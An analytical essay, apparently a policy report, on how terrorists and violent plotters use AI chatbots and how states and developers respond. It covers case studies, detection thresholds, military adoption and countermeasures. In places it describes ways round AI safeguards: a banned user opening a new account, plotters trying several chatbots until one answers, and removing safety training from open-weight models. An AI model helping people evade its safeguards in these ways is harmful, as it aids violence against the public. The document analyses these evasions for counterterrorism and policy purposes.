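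A search engine could probably have answered the questions that police described, although OpenAI has an interest in saying so. The case also provides little evidence about whether AI helps beginners, because the attacker had years of military training. It is unclear whether the answers contributed to the explosion, since a week later officials still didn't know what had set it off.

Whether this was terrorism is disputed. The FBI thought it was probably a suicide. The Black Vault, summarising the police report of November 2025, says officers resisted media pressure to call it terrorism. The Defense Department has classified the manifesto from the soldier's phone, so outsiders can't judge his motive.

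Officials regard the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025 as terrorism. The explosion killed the bomber, injured numerous people and destroyed the clinic. The bomber believed that nobody should be born without their consent. According to the US Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, records from an AI chat application show that he researched explosives almost four months before the attack. Three days after that research, a man who shared his views came to stay with him for two weeks. Prosecutors alleged that this man had sent him materials and that the two spent time "running experiments" in a garage.

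If the allegations are right, the bomber belonged to a cell of two, and his partner gave him much of what a chatbot couldn't. The public account includes the subject of his research but not the chatbot's answers, so it's impossible to say how much those answers helped. Written instructions were available long before chatbots, and the Boston bombers had some in 2013. His attack was the most destructive of the three and the one with the most human help. The older research on tacit knowledge would predict that link, although three cases can't establish a pattern.

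Three days later, a 16-year-old boy stabbed three 14-year-old girls at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. Yle's *School stabber convicted of three counts of attempted murder* reports that he had first made hundreds of AI queries on subjects including anatomy, mass killings, police procedures and manifestos. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* adds that he spent months using a chatbot to refine his plan and manifesto.

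Libraries and search engines cover all of those subjects. The court found that he meant to kill and to become famous for it, but the girls' injuries were superficial, according to the Finnish broadcaster MTV Uutiset. The girls shielded themselves by instinct. Hundreds of answers evidently didn't make him a skilled attacker, though luck may also have limited the injuries. AI may have helped him more with the manifesto, which is a writing task.

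The boy was convicted of attempted murder and went to psychiatric care because an evaluation found him not criminally responsible. Baumgartner (2025), in *AI at the Centre*, interprets the attack as misogynist violent extremism, but notes that the boy was not an avowed incel (a member of the online subculture of men who resent women for rejecting them). Baumgartner also thinks the case shows that AI can be a "force multiplier" for lone actors, but the superficial injuries are poor evidence for that.

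### From "purely theoretical" to a list of cases

In a report published in July 2025, after all three attacks, Jonathan Hall, then the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, still described terrorists' use of generative AI as "purely theoretical". According to Computer Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI ‘purely theoretical’*, Hall expected any gains in attack planning to be "incremental rather than dramatic", and greater for lone attackers than for organised groups. A chatbot might, for example, provide specialist knowledge that an attacker would otherwise need a human contact for.

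Hall knew of only one case in which a chatbot seemed to have discussed planning an attack. Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, talked with an AI companion for weeks before he went to Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Allen (2025), in *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?*, points out that there are now others. Besides the three attacks of 2025, Allen lists a foiled plot in Singapore and an attempted knife attack on Israeli police officers.

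"Purely theoretical" was out of date by the time Hall's report appeared, though "incremental" has held up better. The report's timing probably explains the mistake. Hall normally gives the government a draft in November, and this one covered 2023, so the judgement may well date from late 2024.

Wells (2025) reached a similar view in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, a September article for the research network GNET, and had three cases to examine: Las Vegas, Pirkkala and a June 2025 incident in New York, in which a man accused of throwing a homemade device onto subway tracks said AI had helped him make it. Wells found no public case in which AI gave an attacker a capability that would have been hard to get otherwise. At least two of the three cases were also not clearly terrorism.

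Wells compares terrorists with organised criminals, who adopted AI faster and with clearer results, for example in fraud. Terrorists can use the same cheap and simple tools, so a lack of skill or money is unlikely to be the whole reason they adopted AI more slowly. They may have had less to gain from it.

A chatbot can still matter when information is easy to find, because many people who consider an attack never get far. In a hypothetical example, 100 people start researching an attack, and a fifth of those remaining give up after each evening of confusing reading. If the research takes ten evenings, about 11 people finish it (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). If a chatbot cuts it to three evenings, 51 do. Nearly five times as many people then have a plan, even though none of them has learned anything that wasn't already on the web. Wells's finding is therefore good evidence that chatbots don't give attackers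 new capabilities, but weaker evidence that they don't increase the number of attempts.

Two other surveys looked at more plots. Broekaert and Webber (2025) used their own database and reported a "notable rise" in plotters' use of AI during the year. Their article, *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, was republished by Small Wars Journal that December. Plotters used AI to learn about subjects such as explosives and secrecy, to discuss and refine their tactics with it, and to make pictures of the attack they had in mind. Such pictures might strengthen a plotter's resolve, but they don't add to the plotter's skill.

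The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a Dutch think tank, counted at least eleven plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America between the start of 2025 and October 2026, or about one every two months. Its paper *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026) analyses twelve plots and excludes the use of AI for propaganda. It opens with the case of a teenager whom police arrested in Montreal in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack, allegedly with some help from AI.

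### Do later cases change the picture?

More chat records have become public since Wells wrote. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. A year later, Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) reported that, according to the state attorney general, the accused student's chat logs showed him asking ChatGPT for advice on weapons and on when the campus would be busy. A gun shop could have answered the weapons questions, and a student would already have a fair idea of when his own campus was busy. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT was responsible, according to Ars Technica's *Florida probes ChatGPT role in mass shooting. OpenAI says bot "not responsible"* (2026). The accused was then awaiting trial for murder and attempted murder, not terrorism.

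An explosion in New Delhi in November 2025 is a more serious candidate, because it was deadly and involved a cell. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports Tech Against Terrorism's finding that the al-Qaeda-aligned cell had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making. This doesn't show that the cell depended on ChatGPT, since a cell with links to an experienced movement may also have had human teachers.

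Some cases suggest that chatbots affect motives as well as skills. OECD's *French Teen Used ChatGPT to Plan Terrorist Attacks* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes a 17-year-old whom French police arrested for planning attacks. He and his lawyer said ChatGPT had influenced his radicalisation as well as his planning, although a defendant has a reason to shift blame. In Canada, the family of a child critically wounded in the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting of February 2026 sued OpenAI. Security Management reports their claim that ChatGPT gave the 18-year-old attacker guidance and acted as a trusted confidant. If such claims are right, AI might increase the number of attackers even if it doesn't make them more competent.

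None of these later cases clearly overturns Wells's finding, but the records are unlikely to reveal an exception. Prosecutors publish what they need to prove intent, which rarely includes what the attacker could have learned elsewhere. Most of the chats also involved models from 2025 or earlier, so they can't show what a lone attacker could get from the much stronger models of late 2026.

### Why the counts mislead

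Researchers don't agree on which cases to count. VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026) mentions documented use of AI in four attacks: Las Vegas, Florida, Palm Springs and Tumbler Ridge. Wells's and Allen's lists bring the total to eight incidents. Only Las Vegas is on all three lists, and it may not have been terrorism.

A rising count of AI-assisted plots may also only reflect how common chatbots have become. Wells predicted this problem, since many people now ask a chatbot what they would once have typed into a search engine. ASIS International reports that EU countries recorded 58 completed, failed and foiled terrorist attacks in 2024 and 45 in 2025. If plotters had used AI in 5% of these cases in 2024 and 20% in 2025, the number of AI-assisted plots would have tripled from about three to nine, even if no plotter had become more capable and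 although the total fell.

The surviving records are also unrepresentative. Investigators mostly read the chats of people who were arrested or died in the attack. The databases leave out careful plotters who were never caught, so they could be missing the most effective uses of AI. They also leave out people who asked a chatbot about violence and then gave up, perhaps because it refused or talked them out of it. Police have learned to look for chat histories, so they now find uses of AI that they might have missed in 2023.

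Even a complete record of plotters' AI use wouldn't show whether AI made them more dangerous. The most determined plotters probably do the most research of every kind, so AI users could be more dangerous than other plotters even if AI had no effect. A researcher would need to compare them with similar plotters who didn't use AI, and there are too few cases to do that. In 2024, 34 of the EU's 58 attacks (59%) were completed. If nine of eleven AI-assisted plots had been completed, AI would seem to have helped, but even if the true completion rate were still 59%, nine or more would be completed by chance about one time in ten.

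### Chat records can expose a plot

Records of chatbot conversations can become evidence. Las Vegas police recovered the soldier's chat history from his phone, which helped them establish that he had acted alone. In the Florida case, the chats are part of the court file, according to News4JAX's *Florida attorney general targets OpenAI over ChatGPT’s role in FSU campus shooting* (2026).

These records helped investigators only after the attacks. To prevent an attack, the company has to notice the danger and tell the police. OpenAI had banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account before the shooting, but had not seen the "credible and imminent planning" it required before contacting law enforcement. The attacker opened a second account and kept talking to ChatGPT. OpenAI later promised the Canadian government that it would get better at detecting people who evade its safeguards.

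A company has reason to set a high threshold because would-be attackers are rare. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning an attack, and a very good detector finds 90 of them while wrongly flagging only one in 10,000 of the others. It would still flag about 10,000 harmless people, including novelists and frightened teenagers, so only about one in 112 flagged users would be a real plotter. Human reviewers can remove many of the false alarms, but they may also dismiss a real plotter.

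Requiring an attack to be imminent is also a problem because people often do their research early. The Palm Springs bomber's known queries came almost four months before his attack, so a reviewer might reasonably have seen no sign that an attack was imminent. With a lower threshold, police would learn of more such people but would also receive many more reports about people who meant no harm.

Companies already report many threats. Meta told the Irish Examiner for *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* that it contacted law enforcement more than 800 times in 2025 about possible school attacks. That figure doesn't show how many of the threats were real, or how many of the warnings came from chatbot conversations rather than from Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp, which Meta also runs. A plotter can avoid this monitoring by running an open-weight model on their own computer, although police may still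 find the conversations if they seize it.

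## Do armed forces gain more from AI than their opponents?

AI narrows the knowledge gap between armed forces and violent groups only if the groups gain more from it. States have the same chatbots as the groups they fight, and they also have satellites, intercepted calls and trained analysts. Police who seize a plotter's computer can also use AI to translate and search its contents.

### Adoption in the United States and Nigeria

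In December 2025 the US Defense Department opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its roughly three million military, civilian and contract staff access to commercial chatbots. The first was a version of Google's Gemini for unclassified work. According to War on the Rocks, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 called for faster adoption of advanced AI across the national security agencies. By October some senators wanted closer oversight of the models already in use. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes a proposal for new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors.

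American forces have access to general-purpose AI and are under pressure to use it, but neither is evidence that their staffs plan better with it. The Army could test whether they do at Fort Irwin by giving AI to the staffs of some visiting brigades but not others.

The most plausible gains for armed forces so far are in routine work. Staff officers often copy paragraphs from old orders into new ones, and a language model can draft those paragraphs. In training, the U.S. Army is building a search tool for its lessons learned that could let a lieutenant ask a question in ordinary words instead of looking through hundreds of handbooks. In intelligence, models can transcribe and translate far more material than linguists have time for.

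Nigeria's army is fighting an insurgency that has its own AI units, and the army has fewer resources than American forces to respond with AI of its own. Weak infrastructure and poor governance limit what security forces in many developing countries can do with AI. The African Union's AI strategy names security as a priority, but GNET (2025) found a gap in research on how the strategy could guide counterterrorism.

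The war went badly for Nigeria in 2025. Deaths from terrorism rose 46% to 750, the largest absolute increase of any country, according to the Global Terrorism Index, cited by Vision of Humanity. The index also recorded a rise in ISWAP's attacks from 20 to 92. These figures don't measure what either side gained from AI.

An undermanned base can use AI to draft a guard rota, but it will still be short of guards. AI also depends on honest reports. If officers hide bad news from their superiors, as they do in the coup-proofed armies that Talmadge studied, a model that summarises their reports will give a fluent but misleading account of the war.

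### What a state can add to a chatbot

States have much more data for AI to analyse than their non-state opponents do. CSIS describes systems that transcribe phone calls, translate the transcripts and give each one a threat score, and others that follow vehicles in drone and satellite images. It also expects AI to help agencies connect scattered records, such as unusual purchases and travel. Some of these systems are specialised, but general-purpose models can do much of the language work.

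Suppose an army intercepts 10,000 hours of conversation a week. If a linguist can listen to 40 hours a week, the army needs 250 linguists to hear everything. If a model transcribes the recordings and picks out the 2% most worth hearing, five linguists can check those 200 hours. An insurgency with the same model would save no labor this way, because it has no such recordings.

The example assumes that the model picks the right 2% of calls. It may do this badly in Kanuri, a language widely spoken in Borno, and an important call might be among the 98% that nobody hears. Insurgents who speak Kanuri at home don't have this problem.

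States also have an advantage in computing power. A state can run a large model on its own secure machines and connect it to its archives, while Boko Haram's units used commercial subscriptions and, in one case, a solar-powered room.

Trained staff can also make the same model more useful by catching errors in its plans. Suppose one in five of a chatbot's plans contains a serious error. If an army's staff catches three-quarters of these errors and a commander working alone catches a quarter, the army acts on a bad plan 5% of the time and the commander 15% of the time.

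A state can then use its supply system to carry out the plan. If AI finds that a brigade needs more fuel at a certain crossroads, the army has tankers, drivers and an office that can send them. Connecting sensors to weapons can also save time. Vision of Humanity reports that the time between choosing a target and firing has fallen from about a day with the cruise missiles of the 1990s to as little as five seconds with autonomous systems in wars such as Ukraine's. The comparison exaggerates AI's effect because the weapons differ and serve different purposes, but it still illustrates a gain that goes mostly to forces with many sensors and weapons.

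### What slows an army down

An army can have all of this and still adopt AI slowly. At the rate of improvement that METR measured, an army that takes a year to approve a model will be using one that can handle software tasks only about a tenth as long as those the newest models can handle. An insurgent who has a credit card, or a friend abroad with one, can subscribe to a new model on the day it is released.

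Security rules also limit how much armed forces gain from AI. A brigade's current plan is usually classified, so its officers can't put it into a chatbot approved only for unclassified work. They can ask how to organise a river crossing in general, but not whether the crossing they have planned will work. Insurgents can type in their whole plan, though they risk leaving a copy with the company that runs the chatbot.

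States also have legal duties that armed groups ignore. By July 2026 a US Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Complying with such duties takes time, but some of that time is useful, because a commander who may have to justify a strike has a reason to check what the AI recommended.

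Errors also do more harm to a state than to its opponents. CSIS warns of automation bias, officials' tendency to accept a computer's output even when the evidence is weak. A false match in a surveillance system can make an innocent person a suspect, and an army that acts on many false matches may drive people towards the insurgency it is fighting. CSIS wants states to have independent experts audit counterterrorism systems rather than rely on assurances from the companies that sell them.

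Lost practice is the least visible drawback of using AI. In August 2025 a retired American colonel, a former intelligence officer with special operations units, warned counterterrorism forces against relying too much on language models. The colonel quoted President Eisenhower's remark that "plans are worthless, but planning is everything". Officers who work through a plan learn how its parts depend on each other, so they know what to change when something goes wrong. If a model writes the plan, the officers may get a better plan but understand it less.

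The evidence for this warning is indirect, because it comes from an experiment on people writing essays alone, which is very different from planning an operation with a staff. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues found that people who wrote with ChatGPT showed less brain activity than people who used a search engine or no help, and made less effort as the study went on.

The colonel also objected that language models give analysts no measure of how certain an output is, which is what commanders ask. A model may predict the next word with near certainty and the next ten with far less, but the text looks equally confident. More specialised systems can also fail without warning. The colonel's team had built one to find buildings and road junctions in satellite images, and a version that relied on European data did very badly in North Africa.

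Models have become much more accurate since August 2025, which somewhat weakens the complaint about wrong answers. It may strengthen the point about lost practice, since officers have less reason to do the thinking themselves when AI is usually right. An army that lets AI do its planning may weaken a skill that took decades to build, a risk that doesn't apply to a group that never had a staff.

### From 72 hours to 12

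How much each side gains also depends on the measure. Suppose an army staff needs 72 hours to plan an operation and an insurgent leadership needs 336. Suppose also that AI cuts the army's planning time to 12 hours and the insurgents' to 48.

| Measure | Before AI | With AI | The army's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in planning time | 264 hours | 36 hours | Falls by 86% |
| Ratio of planning times | 4.7 | 4 | Falls by 14% |
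| Who can plan for a chance that lasts 120 hours | Army only | Both | Disappears |
| Who can plan for a chance that lasts 24 hours | Neither | Army only | Appears |

The group has almost caught up when measured by the difference in planning time, but the ratio has changed little because AI cut both sides' planning time by a similar proportion (83% for the army and 86% for the group). The last two rows probably matter most in a war, where a side usually needs to be fast enough for a particular opportunity. For example, the group can now plan a supply run in time if a storm will close a road in five days, but only the army can if the storm is a day away.

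Faster planning is useful only if units can carry out the plan. Suppose the army also needs 120 hours to bring up troops, fuel and ammunition. Its total time then falls from 192 hours to 132, a saving of 31%. If the group's fighters live nearby and can gather in 24 hours, the group's total falls from 360 hours to 72, making it faster than the army.

That result is plausible for a small local action, which needs little beyond the people and equipment already there. For a larger action, the group might first have to spend 30 days collecting supplies. AI would then cut its total time only from 1,056 hours to 768, still nearly six times as long as the army would take. AI may therefore help an insurgency catch up in small local actions while the army keeps its lead in large ones.

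None of these figures measures the quality of the plans. An army might use the 60 hours it saves to rehearse, which would probably help it more than attacking 60 hours earlier. A group that has never had time to rehearse could gain even more from rehearsing, if it has somewhere safe to do it.

### Which countermeasure for which bottleneck?

A state can also try to reduce what its opponent gains, and the best way depends on what the opponent lacks. Refusal training and account monitoring make knowledge harder to get, controls on materials make supplies harder to get, and action against trainers and sponsors makes tacit skill harder to acquire.

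In the earlier five-step calculation, a weak group with AI had a 90% chance of getting the knowledge it needed and a 5.4% chance of succeeding overall. If safeguards lower its chance of getting the knowledge to 60%, its overall chance falls to 3.6%. If controls instead halve its chance of finding people and materials, from 50% to 25%, its overall chance falls to 2.7%. Halving the chance of success at any one step halves the overall chance, so a government should concentrate on the step where it can do this most cheaply.

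Account monitoring could be unusually effective against a group like Boko Haram, whose leaders let only a few trusted people use the chatbots. A company that closed a handful of accounts might cut off many commanders at once. OpenAI told the Washington Examiner that it can disable accounts, block related ones and work with law enforcement. But the group had contacts abroad who managed subscriptions, and they could presumably open new accounts.

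Other companies' safeguards matter too. Former members said the factions used six chatbots. If each one refused a dangerous question 90% of the time, independently of the others, at least one would still answer about 47% of the time (1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47). If one chatbot always answered, the other five's refusals would make no difference. In the Washington Examiner interview, Juelich therefore argues that society is only as strong as its weakest provider. Boko Haram used several American providers and at least one Chinese provider, and Chow reports that the findings prompted calls for the two countries to act together.

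Controls on materials, such as export controls, checks on buyers and protection of stockpiles, work whether or not a group has AI, because a chatbot can't produce ammunition. Defending armouries well may be the most important control against an insurgency that captures its weapons from the army.

Disrupting trainers is likely to have a longer effect than blocking a single AI answer, because a good trainer leaves behind people who can train others. Boko Haram also relied on its foreign trainers for accounts and technical help, so arresting them or stopping them from travelling would have reduced its access to AI. Governments can put pressure on state sponsors, who already have reasons to hold back. CSIS thinks sponsors may not want to give advanced AI to groups that might use it in unexpected ways or provoke a stronger enemy.

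If AI coaching improves, armed groups will need human trainers less, and stopping those trainers will achieve less. The laboratory trial with novices suggests that AI hadn't reduced the need for trainers in manual skills by mid-2025.

### Rules written for rarer threats

Developers' rules focus on catastrophic weapons and don't cover much of what Boko Haram reportedly asked about. In *Closing the Gap*, Heath (2026) compared the risk frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found that none treats terrorism and violent extremism as a distinct area of risk. OpenAI's framework mentions terrorists only as people who might seek chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or high-yield explosive weapons. Heath found the same omission in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers such weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

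All three companies ban terrorist use in their terms. OpenAI has a test category for extremist content, and Anthropic has used extremism as a scenario when testing models. Heath argues that none of this amounts to a formal assessment, with thresholds and a plan for what to do when a model crosses one. Heath recommends regular tests focused on terrorism, a system for companies and governments to share intelligence about misuse, and permanent staff and funding for this work in government AI institutes. These recommendations are informed, but Heath has a commercial interest in them, as the head of a company that turns such tests into governance advice and as a consultant for OpenAI and Anthropic.

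Juelich wants governments and companies to focus on the "operational middle ground", her term for the everyday military problems between propaganda and weapons of mass destruction. According to Small Wars Journal, she also calls for more research and closer cooperation between governments, intelligence services and developers.

Fighters reportedly use AI most in this area, but refusals also work worst here. Almost everyone who asks how to get a motorcycle across a ditch has an innocent reason. A model that refused to answer would frustrate thousands of riders for each insurgent it inconvenienced, and the insurgent could watch a video instead. Safeguards in this area therefore have to depend on who is asking and what else they have asked, but a company often can't know enough about its users to judge.

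Intelligence agencies sometimes have information that AI companies lack. Rebecca Hersman proposes a centre where officials with security clearances and representatives of AI companies could share what they know, assess how particular groups use AI, and run classified tests of models. An agency could then tell a company which patterns to look for. Governments might also use this channel to watch ordinary users, so it would need limits on what companies hand over. CSIS raises this concern about AI surveillance in general and calls for judicial review and transparent oversight.

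Companies have a selfish reason to act early. Breaking Defense (2026) argues that a major AI-assisted attack could lead to hasty, heavy-handed regulation, including direct control of safety filters.

The bill before the US Congress, the *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025), is much milder and would put no duties on AI companies. It would require the secretary of homeland security, in consultation with the director of national intelligence, to assess every year for six years how terrorists' use of generative AI threatens the United States. (Heath's account reverses the two officials' roles.) An unclassified version of each assessment would be public. The bill would also require agencies to share relevant information with the Department of Homeland Security.

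Each assessment would have to analyse incidents from the previous year in which AI was used for propaganda and recruitment, and those in which it was used to develop or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It would not have to cover the use of AI to plan an assault, repair a captured gun or review a failed attack. The department could include these uses, since the assessment's general subject is broad enough, but it could also comply with the law without mentioning the main uses that Juelich's interviewees described.

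The bill hasn't become law. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Subcommittee Chairman Pfluger Requests GAO Review of Threats Posed by AI-Enabled Terrorism* (2026) notes that the House passed it in November 2025. Senators introduced their own version on 11 June 2026, and in September LegiScan's *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2026) still listed it as pending in the Senate's homeland security committee. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, a few weeks from now, the bill will lapse and supporters will have to start again.

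Senator Maggie Hassan, who will lead that committee from January, may want to go further. After GAO investigators got attack plans from four chatbots, she promised that one of her first hearings would cover AI risks and ways to improve safety (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*).

### How far safeguards can reach

Even a strict law on commercial chatbots would have little effect on open-weight models, since a developer can't take back a model that people have downloaded or stop them from removing its safety training. CSIS counted 368,944 text-generation models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, on 26 May 2026. Although many of these are small or are variants of one another, a violent group needs only one good model.

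Fishman, in War on the Rocks, suggests that firms that host open models should account for the risk of terrorist misuse as best they can. A host can refuse to carry a model plainly altered for violent purposes, but it can't delete the copies people already have. A model without safeguards may also have legitimate users, such as researchers who test for dangerous knowledge.

Hardware still limits which models some groups can run. A compressed model needs roughly half a byte of memory for each parameter. The larger Apertus model, with 70 billion parameters, would need about 35 gigabytes, which a powerful desktop computer can hold. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need about 1,400 gigabytes, far more than a few laptops can hold. A group could rent a server, but the provider might notice and report it. So the models a group can run on its own hardware are usually weaker than the best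 open ones, although small models keep improving.

Safeguards on commercial models are therefore best at delaying access to new abilities. If open models that a group can run itself are a year behind commercial ones, a perfect safeguard on every commercial model would delay the group by about a year. The value of that delay depends on what the army does in the meantime. An American unit can wait a year for the first version of equipment it urgently needs, in which case the delay would end before the equipment was in general use. Some defences are much quicker to prepare. A garrison that expects motorcycle attacks can widen its trench in a few days.
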